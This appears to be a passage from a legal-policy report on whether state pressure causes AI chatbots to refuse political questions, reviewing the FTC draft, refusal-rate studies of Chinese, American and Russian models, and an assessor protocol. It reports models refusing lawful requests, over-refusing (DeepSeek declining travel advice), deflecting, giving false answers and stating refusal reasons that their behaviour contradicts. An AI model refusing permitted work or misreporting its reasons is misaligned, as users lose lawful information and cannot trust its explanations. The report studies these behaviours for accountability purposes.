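In *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, Moriarty (2026) reads the draft FTC statement's legal analysis as covering only what companies claim about their models, not what the models say. On that reading, a company may give its chatbot any political slant it likes, provided it does not claim otherwise. But Moriarty adds that, under the draft, the way companies market AI generally implies a claim of neutrality, so a company that says nothing about politics could still be liable unless it publishes a disclaimer.

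According to the National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026), the disclaimer would have to be prominent, not buried in the terms of service, and would have to dispel the idea that the system aims to give the best possible answer. Few companies would want to tell their customers that it doesn't. Mondaq's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement On AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the risk extends to businesses that adapt another company's model, though the draft exempts errors that result only from the limits of the technology. SAN's *FTC takes aim at AI bias* mentions two further exceptions, for content that the First Amendment clearly does not protect, such as child pornography, and for limits that prevent cyberattacks.

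The National Law Review lists "avoiding controversial topics" among the aims other than accuracy that could count as steering under the draft. If a provider quietly made its chatbot deflect every question about abortion, the commission could treat that as deceptive. An open refusal that explained the policy would be safer. The draft may therefore discourage some refusals, unlike most government pressure on chatbots.

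The commission has a great deal of power over these companies. Keith (2026) reports in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that on 30 September it confirmed it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others. The investigation concerns risks to consumers and comes as companies have disclosed AI systems acting beyond users' instructions. Nothing links it to the draft, but a company has an extra reason to satisfy an agency that is investigating it.

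The draft's threat is explicit but general, since it names no company and orders no change to any answer. PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem* notes that the commission has no test for telling an honest mistake from deliberate steering. The commission concedes in a footnote that the line between bias and accuracy "may be difficult to draw". The EFF, a digital rights group that wants the commission to withdraw the draft, says it would "intimidate AI developers". Vague rules can intimidate developers, but nobody has traced a particular change in a chatbot to this draft.

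The commission had not adopted the draft by late 2026. PYMNTS reported after the comment period that there was no date for a final policy, and on 29 November Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) still described it as a proposed statement. Colorado had already replaced the law that prompted much of the argument. Even if adopted, the statement might change little in court because it would only be guidance. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, reviewed the main providers' statements about their products and concluded that the commission may have no viable basis for enforcement. A provider that changed its chatbot in 2026 because of the draft was acting in anticipation.

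### Whether pressure to be neutral restricts expression

A demand for neutrality can amount to censorship, even though it appears to ask for more points of view, because someone has to decide which answers are neutral. No order of five presidents is neutral, so a company could have satisfied Bailey only by moving Trump up the list or not ranking presidents at all. Either way, users would have lost the chatbot's original answer because an official objected to the opinion in it.

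*Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026), a submission from an American technology policy group, argues that the Federal Trade Commission cannot police claims of objectivity without policing objectivity itself. It notes that in 2004 the commission's chairman, Timothy Muris, declined to investigate whether Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" was deceptive, because he saw no way to do so without evaluating the news. It also cites *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said Texas could not correct the mix of views on social media to make it less biased.

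The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, adds that a developer makes editorial decisions when it chooses what its model should output. It cites the example of OpenAI's published specification for ChatGPT, which includes instructions on erotica, extremist agendas and reliable sources. The ACLU accepts that governments can regulate AI that screens job applicants or tenants, because discrimination in such screening is conduct, not speech.

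These arguments concern the company's First Amendment rights. A user's claim under Article 19 rests on her own right to receive information and ideas, including one-sided answers.

There is a reasonable case on the other side, because consumers can't easily see how a company has instructed its chatbot, and a government may punish false advertising without preferring any political view. Szóka and colleagues accept that a chatbot that recommends products because of a hidden payment may be deceiving its users. They also discuss a 1967 case in which the commission acted against the publisher Rodale Press for advertising a book as the answer to any health problem. An outsider could check that claim. If a provider advertised that its chatbot refuses questions about both main parties equally often, a regulator could check that too, by asking the questions and counting the refusals.

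Pressure to be neutral therefore restricts expression when an official with power over the company judges which answers to a contested question are acceptable. It need not restrict expression when the official only compares the product with a specific promise the company chose to make. The FTC's draft falls between the two. It starts from what companies tell their customers, but it largely holds them to a promise it infers from the nature of the product. The ACLU objects that the standard for disclaimers is also open-ended and would give the commission wide discretion over editorial choices.

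### The case for letting officials complain

Officials have to be able to talk to AI companies. A health ministry that finds a chatbot recommending a dangerous dose should tell the provider, and an election authority should report a wrong polling date. Politicians may answer criticism of themselves, and voters benefit from hearing their answers. If every such contact counted as a restriction, a government would have to justify remarks that any private person could make. The US Supreme Court said in *Vullo* that officials may share their views freely and criticise particular beliefs forcefully.

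Some warnings from regulators are also fairly clear examples of persuasion. In October 2025 the Dutch Data Protection Authority said that chatbots from OpenAI, xAI and Mistral were "unreliable and clearly biased" because their voting recommendations tilted towards parties on the far left and far right. Mchangama mentions this in his account of official pressure on chatbots, but a published finding informs voters, and the companies can dispute it. The authority can fine companies under data protection law, so it would matter if it had also privately told them to change their answers or face an inquiry.

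Many government contacts with companies concern serious harm. In January 2026, after people used Grok to make sexualised images of women and children from ordinary photographs, India's technology ministry gave X 72 hours to report what it had done about the images. It warned that the company could lose its legal protection for content that users post. The deadline and stated penalty made this more coercive than anything Senator Blackburn said about Gemma.

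These factors establish only whether the state has restricted expression, and a restriction violates Article 19 only if the state cannot justify it. Sexual deepfakes injure identifiable people, so the ministry could argue that it was protecting the rights of others, but it would still have to show which law it relied on. That is much easier for sexual images of children, which Indian law already banned, than for Gemini's answer about Modi.

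## How to show that a state caused a refusal

A user may be able to show that a government banned a subject and that a chatbot won't discuss it. She still has to link the two, as the plaintiffs had to in *Murthy v. Missouri*, because the chatbot might have refused anyway. Researchers have measured refusals by several dozen models, and their methods help separate a government's demand from other causes, but they haven't proved that a particular rule caused a particular refusal.

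### Five possible causes

A refusal may come from a state rule, such as a ban or a licensing test, or it may be anticipatory, because the company guessed what officials wanted. The chatbot avoids the subject in both cases, so testing it alone will rarely show which happened. Dates help more, because a refusal that began before any official demand can't have been a response to one. An assessor will usually need documents as well.

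General caution is another possible cause. Developers train models to decline requests that look dangerous or contentious, and some models decline a lot of them. An assessor can check for this by making the same request about another country.

Missing knowledge can also look like censorship. A model can't describe an event that is missing from its training data. If it can't answer a question about the event unaided, but can summarise a news report about it that the assessor supplies, it probably lacked the facts.

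Finally, a model may have learned from censored training data what to omit and which official phrases to use. The state has then influenced the answer without asking the company for anything. Comparing answers across languages helps detect this, because most of the censored text is in the state's own language. Testing foreign models also helps, because they learned from much of the same web.

A refusal can have more than one cause. A model's training data may contain little about a protest because censors deleted the reports, and the developer may also have trained the model to refuse questions about protests. The state then can't easily argue that its rule made no difference, since the rule also discourages the developer from adding the missing information.

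### Comparing Chinese and American models

*Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, by Jennifer Pan of Stanford and Xu Xu of Princeton, compares how four Chinese and five American models responded to 145 questions about Chinese politics. Pan and Xu drew the questions from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages blocked by the government. They asked each question in 100 separate conversations, but could not complete that many with Baidu's Ernie Bot. The table gives the refusal rates for questions in Chinese.

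| Model | Year of test | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% |
| Five American models | 2023 and 2025 | 0% to 2.8% |

Thirty of the 145 questions were about less sensitive matters, such as regulations and top leaders, on which Baidu's censored search engine returned information. The Chinese and American models differed much less on these questions. If Chinese models refused more because of weaker engineering or a general reluctance to answer, the gap should have been similar on both kinds of question. Pan and Xu conclude that these factors can't explain the whole difference.

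This control is less useful for ruling out censored training data as the cause. Censors also concentrate on sensitive subjects, so a model trained on what they left would do worse on the same questions.

Comparing languages tests more directly whether Chinese training text explains the refusals. Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, as one would expect if that text were partly responsible. But the difference between languages within each model was much smaller than the difference between the Chinese and American models, so training data probably contributed to the refusals but doesn't fully explain them. This is not conclusive, because a model can carry what it learned in one language into another.

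ChatGLM provides a rough before-and-after comparison. Pan and Xu tested a version released before China's Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, and it refused far less often than the three later Chinese models. We would expect this difference if the Measures had caused refusals. But ChatGLM is only one model, and Pan and Xu point out that its academic origins might explain why it refused less often.

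They describe their study as observational and do not claim to have shown that regulation caused the refusals. They also sent their questions through an API, which lets software query a model directly, so they may have missed restrictions in the consumer apps. When they tried the services by hand, they found restrictions on whole conversations and accounts as well as on single answers.

An assessor should also be careful about inferring the rule from the refusal. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and they suggest that nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong may be the reason. No published Chinese rule bans tourist advice. If they are right about the inscriptions, this was over-refusal by a system built to catch something else.

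### Changing only the country

Chinese and American models differ in many ways besides the laws that apply to their developers. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* by comparing each model with itself. They wrote 216 lawful and peaceful political requests, as if from an ordinary citizen, on 18 subjects such as pensions and voter identification. Each request had a version set in China, one in a foreign democracy and one in an invented place. The versions differed only in the names of the cities and the word for the government.

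They submitted the requests in English to four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi), four American ones and two small models whose weights anyone can download. The models openly refused this often:

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
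| Two downloadable models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for organising a lawful petition in a Canadian city, but when asked about Chinese cities, it refused and pointed the user to official channels.

General caution about petitions can't explain this, because the petition was the same. Lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain it either, since the Chinese models helped with most requests about invented cities.

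Liu and colleagues also separated the effect of criticism from that of collective action. Half of the requests asked for help organising other people, for instance in a petition, boycott or strike, and the other half asked for research or writing that one person could do alone. The Chinese models refused 59.7% of the organising requests and 32.6% of the individual ones. Even when the user supported the government, refusals rose from 23.6% for individual requests to 53.7% for organising requests. For non-political community activities, the increase was only 8 percentage points.

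This pattern of refusals resembles the censorship of Chinese social media that Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts described in 2013. The censors often tolerated criticism of the government but removed posts that might lead to collective action. The resemblance is evidence that the models' refusals have a political origin, but it doesn't show whether the developers followed a rule, guessed what officials wanted or trained their models on text that censors had filtered.

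The Chinese models also refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone, though they could apparently tell these from requests to mobilise people. When Liu and colleagues asked the four models, in Chinese, only to classify the requests, three always did so and correctly labelled 95.2% of this criticism as not mobilising anyone. The fourth, Doubao, refused to classify 62 of 432 items, all of them about organising political activity in China. Classifying a request doesn't help an organiser, so Doubao seems to have been reacting to the subject.

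The American models' results are a reason for caution about the comparison. These models refused 22.9% of the Chinese versions but almost none of the foreign or invented ones, although their developers had not gone through China's licensing tests. Training may have taught them that political organising is dangerous in China, leading them to refuse requests that could put the user at risk. If so, some of the Chinese models' refusals could have the same cause, though the effect was much larger in those models.

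Averages by country of origin can also mislead. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues compared harmful political requests, such as help in manipulating an election, with equally severe non-political ones. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18.4 points larger for the political requests. But about a quarter of the possible ways to split the eight models into two groups of four gave a difference at least that large, and the effect disappeared when the researchers left out two of the American models.

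Two AI reviewers classified the replies, and human coders checked a sample of 480. Liu and colleagues say they can't identify regulation as the cause, or tell whether a refusal came from a model's weights or the provider's other software.

### The Oversight Board's test from Australia

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from six companies in March 2026. It covered five jurisdictions that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each jurisdiction, researchers picked four targets, such as a named leader or the government as a whole, and asked each model seven kinds of request about every target, five times each. Of 14,000 attempts, 476 failed for technical reasons, leaving 13,524 responses.

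Two of the requests were for critical material, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. The models refused 34% of these when the target was in a restrictive jurisdiction and 14% when it was in a permissive one. In both groups, they refused 41% of requests for political opinions and nearly all requests that involved violence (92% and 94%). A general reluctance to discuss restrictive countries would probably have led them to refuse more opinion requests about those countries too.

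The Oversight Board says it can't determine whether the refusals come from bias in the training data, the developers' safety training, deliberate restrictions or a combination of these. The results for individual models support this caution. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% of requests for critical material about restrictive jurisdictions and none about permissive ones, while xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused no requests about either. Thailand's laws, for example, are the same for both companies, so the laws alone can't explain why the models behaved differently.

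Taiwan's refusal rate is also hard to explain by law alone. The Board counts Taiwan as permissive, yet it had the fifth-highest rate of the ten jurisdictions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwan, against an average of 7.5% for the other four permissive jurisdictions. No law in Taiwan required those refusals. The model may have linked Taiwan with China, or treated it as a contentious subject in its own right.

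The researchers sent every prompt in English from an Australian internet address, to models that ran mainly on American computers, and they switched off the hosting companies' optional safety filters. The study therefore shows that someone in Brisbane may have trouble getting help with a flyer that is legal there, but not what a user in Bangkok or Istanbul would receive. If Thailand had ordered a provider to block criticism of the king for users in Thailand, this test would not have detected the block.

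### What the language and wording of a refusal can show

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) analysed 156,486 replies from 14 models that were asked about political figures. The prompt was "Tell me about" followed by one of 2,371 names, in whichever of the UN's six official languages the model supported. The models refused 3.3% of the time.

Russia's YandexGPT and GigaChat refused most often when prompted in Russian and when asked about people born in Russia, although YandexGPT also refused often in Spanish. Noels and colleagues suggest that the companies behind these chatbots may have designed their restrictions for a domestic audience. Russia's speech laws would give them a reason to.

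A model can refuse requests about its own country most often even if no state demands it. With its default safety filters on, Google's Gemini refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries, though no American law required it to. A company may worry most about politics in its main market, where a mistake would lose it the most customers.

The form of a refusal can indicate where it arose. Noels and colleagues distinguished error messages, stock replies that appeared word for word in answer to different questions, and refusals that the model composed. Error messages and stock replies suggest a filter separate from the model, and both Russian models gave stock replies. Someone has to write a stock reply and decide when it appears, so missing knowledge is unlikely to explain it. However, the company could have made that decision itself, without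 the state requiring it.

When asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, the son of the former American president, YandexGPT replied that many websites had information on the topic and linked to a search page. This is only one example, but it is relevant to the evasive answers that Fadeyev complained about in 2024. If YandexGPT also deflected questions about American politics, its evasions probably extended beyond the subjects that Russian law made dangerous to discuss.

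Some of the refusals that models composed themselves stated that the model did not know the person, which may well have been true. But Noels and colleagues note that models often invent an answer when they do not know a person, so admitting ignorance more readily about certain people could be a kind of caution.

### How state media affects models without an order

In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues studied state influence on training text, which precedes any decision a developer makes about refusals. They searched the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, a large public collection of training text, for long passages that matched news articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions,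 the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news websites, so excluding those sites wouldn't remove most of this text.

The researchers then trained Llama 2, an American model, further on articles that the Chinese state had scripted. After 6,400 articles, it answered questions in Chinese about China's government more favourably than the original model almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, while the model trained on 64,000 articles called China a democratic country.

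In another experiment, nine people compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On questions that had nothing to do with China, they chose the Chinese-language answer about half the time. A wider test of 37 countries found that where the press was less free, models tended to be more favourable to the government in that country's language, though this is only a correlation.

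Waight and colleagues measured how favourable the answers were, not how often models refused, so they have not shown that state media causes refusals. Their work is most relevant when a chatbot gives an official-sounding or false answer, as Qwen did about Tiananmen. Such an answer is weak evidence of a mandate, because American models can repeat Beijing's position without an order from Beijing. If foreign models give similar answers in the same language, the training data is a likely cause. The state may still have violated Article 19 by censoring the original reports, but the user's complaint would then concern that censorship and not an order to the chatbot's provider.

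### Why a model's stated reason is weak evidence

Qwen's remark to Hall about the Cyberspace Administration was only a lead. A model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, so it may be repeating reasons from its training data.

In examples that the Oversight Board collected, Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer criticising Xi Jinping, and at least once wrote that it couldn't do this for "any other political leader" either. It refused four of five requests about President Erdoğan of Turkey and wrote that its rule applied to "any political figure, regardless of country". It then produced all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles III. The refusals therefore had some cause other than the rule that the model described.

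Google's Gemini 3 Pro declined to criticise the King of Thailand and mentioned Thailand's lèse-majesté laws, which make it a crime to insult the monarchy. Google could have instructed the model to respect those laws, or the model could have learned to associate them with the king from news reports about him, which often mention them.

An assessor can still use a stated reason to work out which law or policy to look up. She can also test it. If a chatbot says it never criticises heads of state, she can ask it to criticise ten of them. A stock message that the provider's staff wrote deserves more weight than one the model composed, because the staff knew about the restriction, though they may have had reasons to leave out the government's part in it.

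### How deflection affects the count

Liu and colleagues repeated their test in Chinese with the four Chinese models. The models deflected in 23% of their answers to political requests, compared with 2% in English, for example by recommending official channels or hedging so heavily that the answer was of little use. Counting only open refusals would therefore overstate how helpful the models were in Chinese. The gap between requests about China and those about foreign countries was about 62 percentage points in English and about 20 in Chinese. Counting deflections as failures to help widened the Chinese gap, but it remained smaller than the English one.

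The researchers behind the main studies drew the line in different places:

| Study | What counts as a refusal | How it treats deflection |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and Xu | Replies with phrases such as "sorry", "I cannot" or "I do not know", within a length limit | May appear in a separate measure of inaccurate answers |
| Liu and colleagues | Open refusals and blocks by the provider's platform | As a separate category |
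| Oversight Board | Open refusals, and flyers or poems that don't criticise the target | As a refusal |
| Noels and colleagues | Errors, stock replies and complete failures to answer | As a refusal if the reply contains no answer; they measure omissions separately |

Refusal rates from different studies are not comparable, even for the same company's models. Pan and Xu's list of phrases includes "I do not know", so their figures may combine missing knowledge with deliberate withholding.

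False answers are even harder to classify. When Pan and Xu asked about Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, one Chinese model described him as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. They found that about 22% of DeepSeek's replies were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models they checked.

### A protocol for one suspected refusal

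Suppose that a dam collapses in a country that has joined the ICCPR. On 1 March the regulator orders chatbot providers to stop discussing the number of deaths. On 10 March a user asks a popular chatbot how many people died, and it declines to answer. An assessor could test the refusal like this:

1. Save the exact question and reply, with the date, the version of the app, the country of the account and the user's location.
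2. Repeat the question in new conversations, preferably 100 times, because the same model can answer once and refuse the next time.
3. Ask matched questions that change one thing at a time. Ask about deaths in a dam collapse abroad, then about the local dam's height. Ask for a critical comment on the government's response, then for help in organising a petition about it.
4. Paste in a news report about the collapse and ask for a summary.
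5. Ask everything in the country's main language and in English, using translations that a native speaker has checked.
6. Repeat the questions from inside and outside the country, and change the account's country separately from the internet address.
7. If the developer publishes the model's weights, run the same version on an independent computer, without the provider's instructions or filters.
8. Compare the results with transcripts from before 1 March, and put the same questions to chatbots that the order doesn't cover.
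9. Ask two people to sort the replies into full answers, partial answers, open refusals, deflections and false answers, without telling them which test each reply came from.

Asking a chatbot a question only a few times cannot rule out a high refusal rate. If it answers five times without refusing, its refusal rate could be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. The upper limit falls to about 14% after 20 answers without a refusal, and to about 3% after 100. The Oversight Board's five repetitions were enough for averages across thousands of replies, but would not be enough to estimate the refusal rate for one question.

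Testing from inside the country can put people at risk. Russia, for example, punishes some deliberate searches for extremist material, and a provider may keep logs that link questions to a user. If nobody can do the local tests safely, an assessor should omit them and accept a less certain conclusion.

Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, used a method close to step 4. They gave models Wikipedia passages on 421 topics and asked them to repeat the text. A model that refuses to repeat a passage it was given can't be refusing because it lacks the facts.

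Dai and colleagues also ran the test at regular intervals, which let them notice changes that companies had not announced. In early September 2025, GPT-5 began refusing material about medication abortion, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill that would let people sue anyone who distributed the drugs by mail. Dai and colleagues treat this as a lead to investigate, because companies change their models for many reasons and the two events may be unrelated. This is why step 8 includes chatbots that the order does not cover. If all the chatbots became more cautious in the same week, the order is a less likely explanation.

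The results would support the different causes as follows:

| Cause | Results that support it | Results that count against it |
|---|---|---|
| State rule | Refusals start soon after the order, match its subject and affect several providers that it covers | The same refusals existed before the order, or are as common where it has no force |
| Anticipatory refusal | Refusals start after a threat or a vague law, go further than any known demand and vary between companies | A specific order came first and matches the refusal closely |
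| General caution | The chatbot also refuses the question about a dam abroad | It refuses only about this country |
| Missing knowledge | The chatbot gives vague or wrong details but summarises the news report | It refuses to summarise the report |
| Censored training data | The downloaded model gives incomplete or official-sounding answers, especially in the local language, and foreign models do the same | The downloaded model gives an accurate answer that the app withholds |

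Suppose the chatbot gave the death toll in all 20 saved conversations from February, before the order. In March it refuses in 95 out of 100 conversations, in both languages, but only for users inside the country. It still discusses dam collapses in other countries, and the downloaded model still gives the death toll. Missing knowledge, censored training data and general caution are then poor explanations. The provider has probably added a filter or an instruction, and the order is the most likely reason.

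The conclusion would change if the developer had released the downloaded model in February and that model also refused. The order could not have caused that refusal, though it might now prevent the developer from removing it. If the refusals began on 20 February, a day after a minister publicly threatened the company, the assessor would have to decide whether the threat was coercive.

Post-training may have put a refusal into the weights because of an earlier rule, so a refusal from the downloaded model in step 7 doesn't rule out state involvement. An answer from the downloaded model is more informative, because it shows that the model had the information and that something in the provider's service withheld it. The assessor must check that the app uses the same version of the model.

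No set of prompts can show why the company's staff made a change. For that the assessor needs documents:

- the order, rule or letter, with its date, its recipients and the subjects it covers;
- messages between officials and the company, including notes of meetings and calls;
- keyword lists, question banks and test results that the company gave a regulator to obtain a licence;
- the chatbot's system instructions and filter lists from before and after the change;
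- internal records of who approved the change and what reason they gave.

The company's internal records are the best evidence that a state's order caused a refusal, since the order itself proves only that the state made the demand. Suppose a chatbot refuses to give a death toll. If the records show that engineers blocked the figure on 3 March "to comply with the regulator's notice", there is little doubt that the order caused the refusal. The claim against the state is much weaker if the company had approved the same filter in January because the chatbot kept inventing casualty figures.

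Users can rarely get these documents themselves and may have to rely on a court, a former employee, a journalist or the company's own disclosures. In *Bleier v. Uruguay* (1982), a case about a man who disappeared after his arrest, the Human Rights Committee held that the burden of proof can't rest on the complainant alone, because often only the state has the relevant information. A user with careful test results and a published order could therefore reasonably ask the state to produce its correspondence with the provider.

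## Testing legality and legitimate aim

Once an assessor has traced a refusal to a state's demand, the state must justify that demand. It must identify both a law that authorised the demand and an aim from the closed list in Article 19(3). A state can meet one requirement and fail the other. For example, a precise statute may serve an aim outside that list, or an official may pursue a legitimate aim without statutory authority.

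The findings on mainland China's rules are hypothetical, because China is not a party to the ICCPR. They would apply directly if Hong Kong or Macao adopted the same rules.

### The legality standard

In paragraphs 24 to 26 of General Comment No. 34, the UN Human Rights Committee sets these conditions for a law that restricts expression:

- It is not traditional, religious or other customary law (paragraph 24).
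- It is public and precise, and does not give those who apply it "unfettered discretion" (paragraph 25).
- It is compatible with the Covenant, including the ban on discrimination, and so are its penalties (paragraph 26).

A law in this sense need not be an act of parliament. The Committee accepts the law of contempt of court, for example, which judges developed in some countries. China's Interim Measures would therefore not fail the legality test merely because ministries issued them.

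An assessor can often set aside disputes about whether a restriction is valid under domestic law. In *Irina Fedotova v. Russian Federation* (2012), the UN Human Rights Committee considered the case of a Russian activist fined for displaying posters about homosexuality. She argued that Russia's constitution allowed only federal law to restrict her speech, but the court had fined her under a regional law. The Committee did not decide the point, because even a valid domestic law has to be compatible with the Covenant (paragraph 10.4).

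A chatbot provider must obey the restriction and also apply it to users by deciding which answers to block. The Committee presumably had officials in mind when it wrote that laws must guide "those charged with their execution". But if the rule is unclear, a provider that fears losing its licence is likely to block too much, and users lose lawful answers whether an official or the provider decides what to block.

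### Whether "core socialist values" are precise enough

China would have to rely on the 31 risks in its national standard, because the twelve values alone are too general to guide a developer. For some risks, such as infringing copyright or promoting pornography, a developer can work out reasonably well what is covered. "Harming the national image" is much harder to work out, because it could cover a report on air pollution or a joke about the national football team. Four of the 31 are catch-all categories, such as "other types of discriminatory content".

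The standard issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China also calls for each provider to write its own criteria for recognising all 31 risks. Two companies could therefore interpret "national image" differently and both follow the standard. In that case, the companies rather than the law would determine what users may read.

China could answer that every legal system uses general terms. Article 19(3) itself leaves "public order" undefined, and in *Sunday Times v. United Kingdom* (1979) the European Court of Human Rights accepted that many laws are inevitably vague and that practice has to settle their meaning. China could also point out that providers have lawyers and deal with officials during filing, and that the standard requires refusals only in obvious cases.

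A broad term can be precise enough if courts or regulators have explained it in public. Explanations given only to the company don't count, since the public must have access to the law. Courts could narrow "national image" in published judgments, but a provider that wants its chatbot approved has little reason to sue the regulator when it can retrain the model instead. Unless China can produce such judgments, the national-image category would probably fail for lack of precision, while the ban on pornography might well pass. An assessor should therefore make a finding on the category behind the refusal, not on the regulation as a whole.

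### Whether a recommended standard can count as law

Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes an earlier draft of the requirements as a supporting document that adds practical detail to the Interim Measures. If the final standard has the same role, the Measures are the law and the standard helps people understand them. General Comment No. 34 doesn't rule out this arrangement. A published building code can similarly clarify a general duty to build safely, even if builders may meet that duty in other ways.

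But China would then be relying on the standard for precision without being bound by it. Officials can ask for more than the standard requires, as provincial offices reportedly do. A provider that chooses another method can't tell from the standard whether officials will accept it.

The standard should count in the state's favour to the extent that officials follow it. If an official insisted on a 97% refusal rate instead of the published 95%, or told a company to add a particular protest to its keyword list, the assessor would need to find a public rule beyond the standard that authorised the demand.

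### Whether users can foresee a refusal

Chinese providers do not have to publish their question banks or keyword lists. A user can read that a chatbot must not harm the national image, but she can't check whether her question about a factory fire is on the list.

There are good reasons to keep some lists secret. Developers could train their models to pass a published test without changing the models' behavior elsewhere, and a published list of blocked terms shows people how to evade the filter. Democracies also have secret lists, such as the confidential list of web addresses with images of child sexual abuse that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, gives to internet companies. Few people think the charity should publish the list.

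British law, however, defines those images independently of the list. Anyone can know what the list is supposed to include without seeing it, and a court could compare a disputed entry with the definition. A court cannot make that comparison with the published words "national image". Instead, the keyword list and the question bank largely define what is forbidden, so keeping them secret keeps part of the rule secret.

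Users need to know the rule because asking too many forbidden questions can get their service suspended. The standard requires providers to offer a complaints channel and to handle complaints within a time limit. This helps protect users against a provider's mistakes, but it does not let them challenge the state's rule, and the provider may be unable to explain its decision without revealing the list.

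The Global Network Initiative recommends that governments clearly define prohibited content and let independent judicial bodies decide whether content is legal. In *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (2025), Wisniak finds that automated content moderation often lacks the transparency needed to show that it meets the three-part test. She is writing about moderation of users' posts, but the point applies at least as strongly to chatbots, whose users may never see what the software removed.

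### Russia's values check and its speech laws

Russia's AI law leaves the procedure for checking a model's values to the Government. Parliaments often leave technical detail to ministers, and this is not a defect in itself. To meet the legality requirement, however, the law and the rules made under it must limit what officials can decide.

For several months there was little to assess. The law took effect on 1 September 2026, but in October the presidential official Tatyana Matveeva said that the rules on cultural and spiritual values were still being drafted, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Разрабатываются подзаконные акты о духовных ценностях в искусственном интеллекте* (2026). A developer seeking approved status at that point could read the list of values but not find out how they would apply to a chatbot.

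The European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body that follows media law, reports that Russia's parallel law on films also leaves "traditional values" undefined and relies on the 17 values in Decree No. 809. In August 2025 a centre at Moscow's Higher School of Economics, a university that the Government founded, warned of "a risk of subjective and potentially arbitrary decisions".

The best defence of the AI rules is that the November draft would reduce this risk. CNews reports that the ministry calls the Ivannikov Institute an "independent" laboratory. The draft also provides for published test tasks, a way to contest the result and a public register. Meduza's *Russia’s State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026) reports that the law's principles include human rights and freedoms alongside respect for traditional values. Officials could in theory interpret the values in light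 of those rights.

These safeguards mostly concern the institute's finding. The application then goes to the security agencies for approval and after that to a government commission. Vedomosti's account of the draft lists no grounds on which the agencies or the commission may refuse it. If the final rules let the agencies reject a model without stated grounds, that stage would violate the ban on unfettered discretion, however careful the institute's tests were. Vedomosti also describes the institute's task as checking compliance with the law and "cultural context", which is looser than the statute's "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

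*Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026) names Sber, T-Bank, Yandex and MTS as the leading developers and notes that all four depend on state licences, contracts and goodwill. That dependence weakens an argument Russia might make, that these concerns are irrelevant because developers apply for the status voluntarily. Under paragraph 41 of General Comment No. 34, states should also not use subsidies to media outlets in a way that impedes freedom of expression. This applies to AI models only by analogy, but the analogy is close where support depends on what a model tells its users.

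Russia's older speech laws raise different problems. The register of extremist materials is public, so a provider can identify the listed pamphlet that its model must not reproduce. The ban on the "international LGBT movement" does not specify what a model must refuse. In paragraph 46 of General Comment No. 34, the Human Rights Committee says states should clearly define offences such as "extremist activity", citing its earlier observations on Russia.

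Russian courts have broadened some of these vague laws when they could have narrowed them. They have treated the Defence Ministry's version of events as the truth and private telephone calls as public statements, which extends the "false information" offence beyond its apparent meaning. A company can now predict fairly well that an accurate answer about Bucha is legally risky. That predictability might help the state meet the legality test, but the state would still have to find a legitimate aim.

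### Pressure without a legal basis

An official's threat against a company fails the legality test if he has no legal authority to make it, whatever his purpose. A law specifies what the company must stop doing, limits the official's power, and gives a court a basis for reviewing his actions. A warning by telephone does none of this. A general power to investigate companies is not enough unless it also authorises the official to demand the change he wants.

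Governments can reply that informal contact is faster and gentler than prosecution. That is a good reason to let officials inform and persuade companies, which needs no special law because it restricts nobody. If a company declines, a ministry that wants to force the change can use an existing safety law or ask a court for an order.

A state can also cite a law after it has acted. The UN Human Rights Committee expects the state to give details of the law and of the actions that fall within it (paragraph 27), so an assessor should check whether the law covers the chatbot's answer. The rule that the Indian minister cited against Gemini gave his threat no legal basis if it does not cover a chatbot's own text.

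### The closed list of aims

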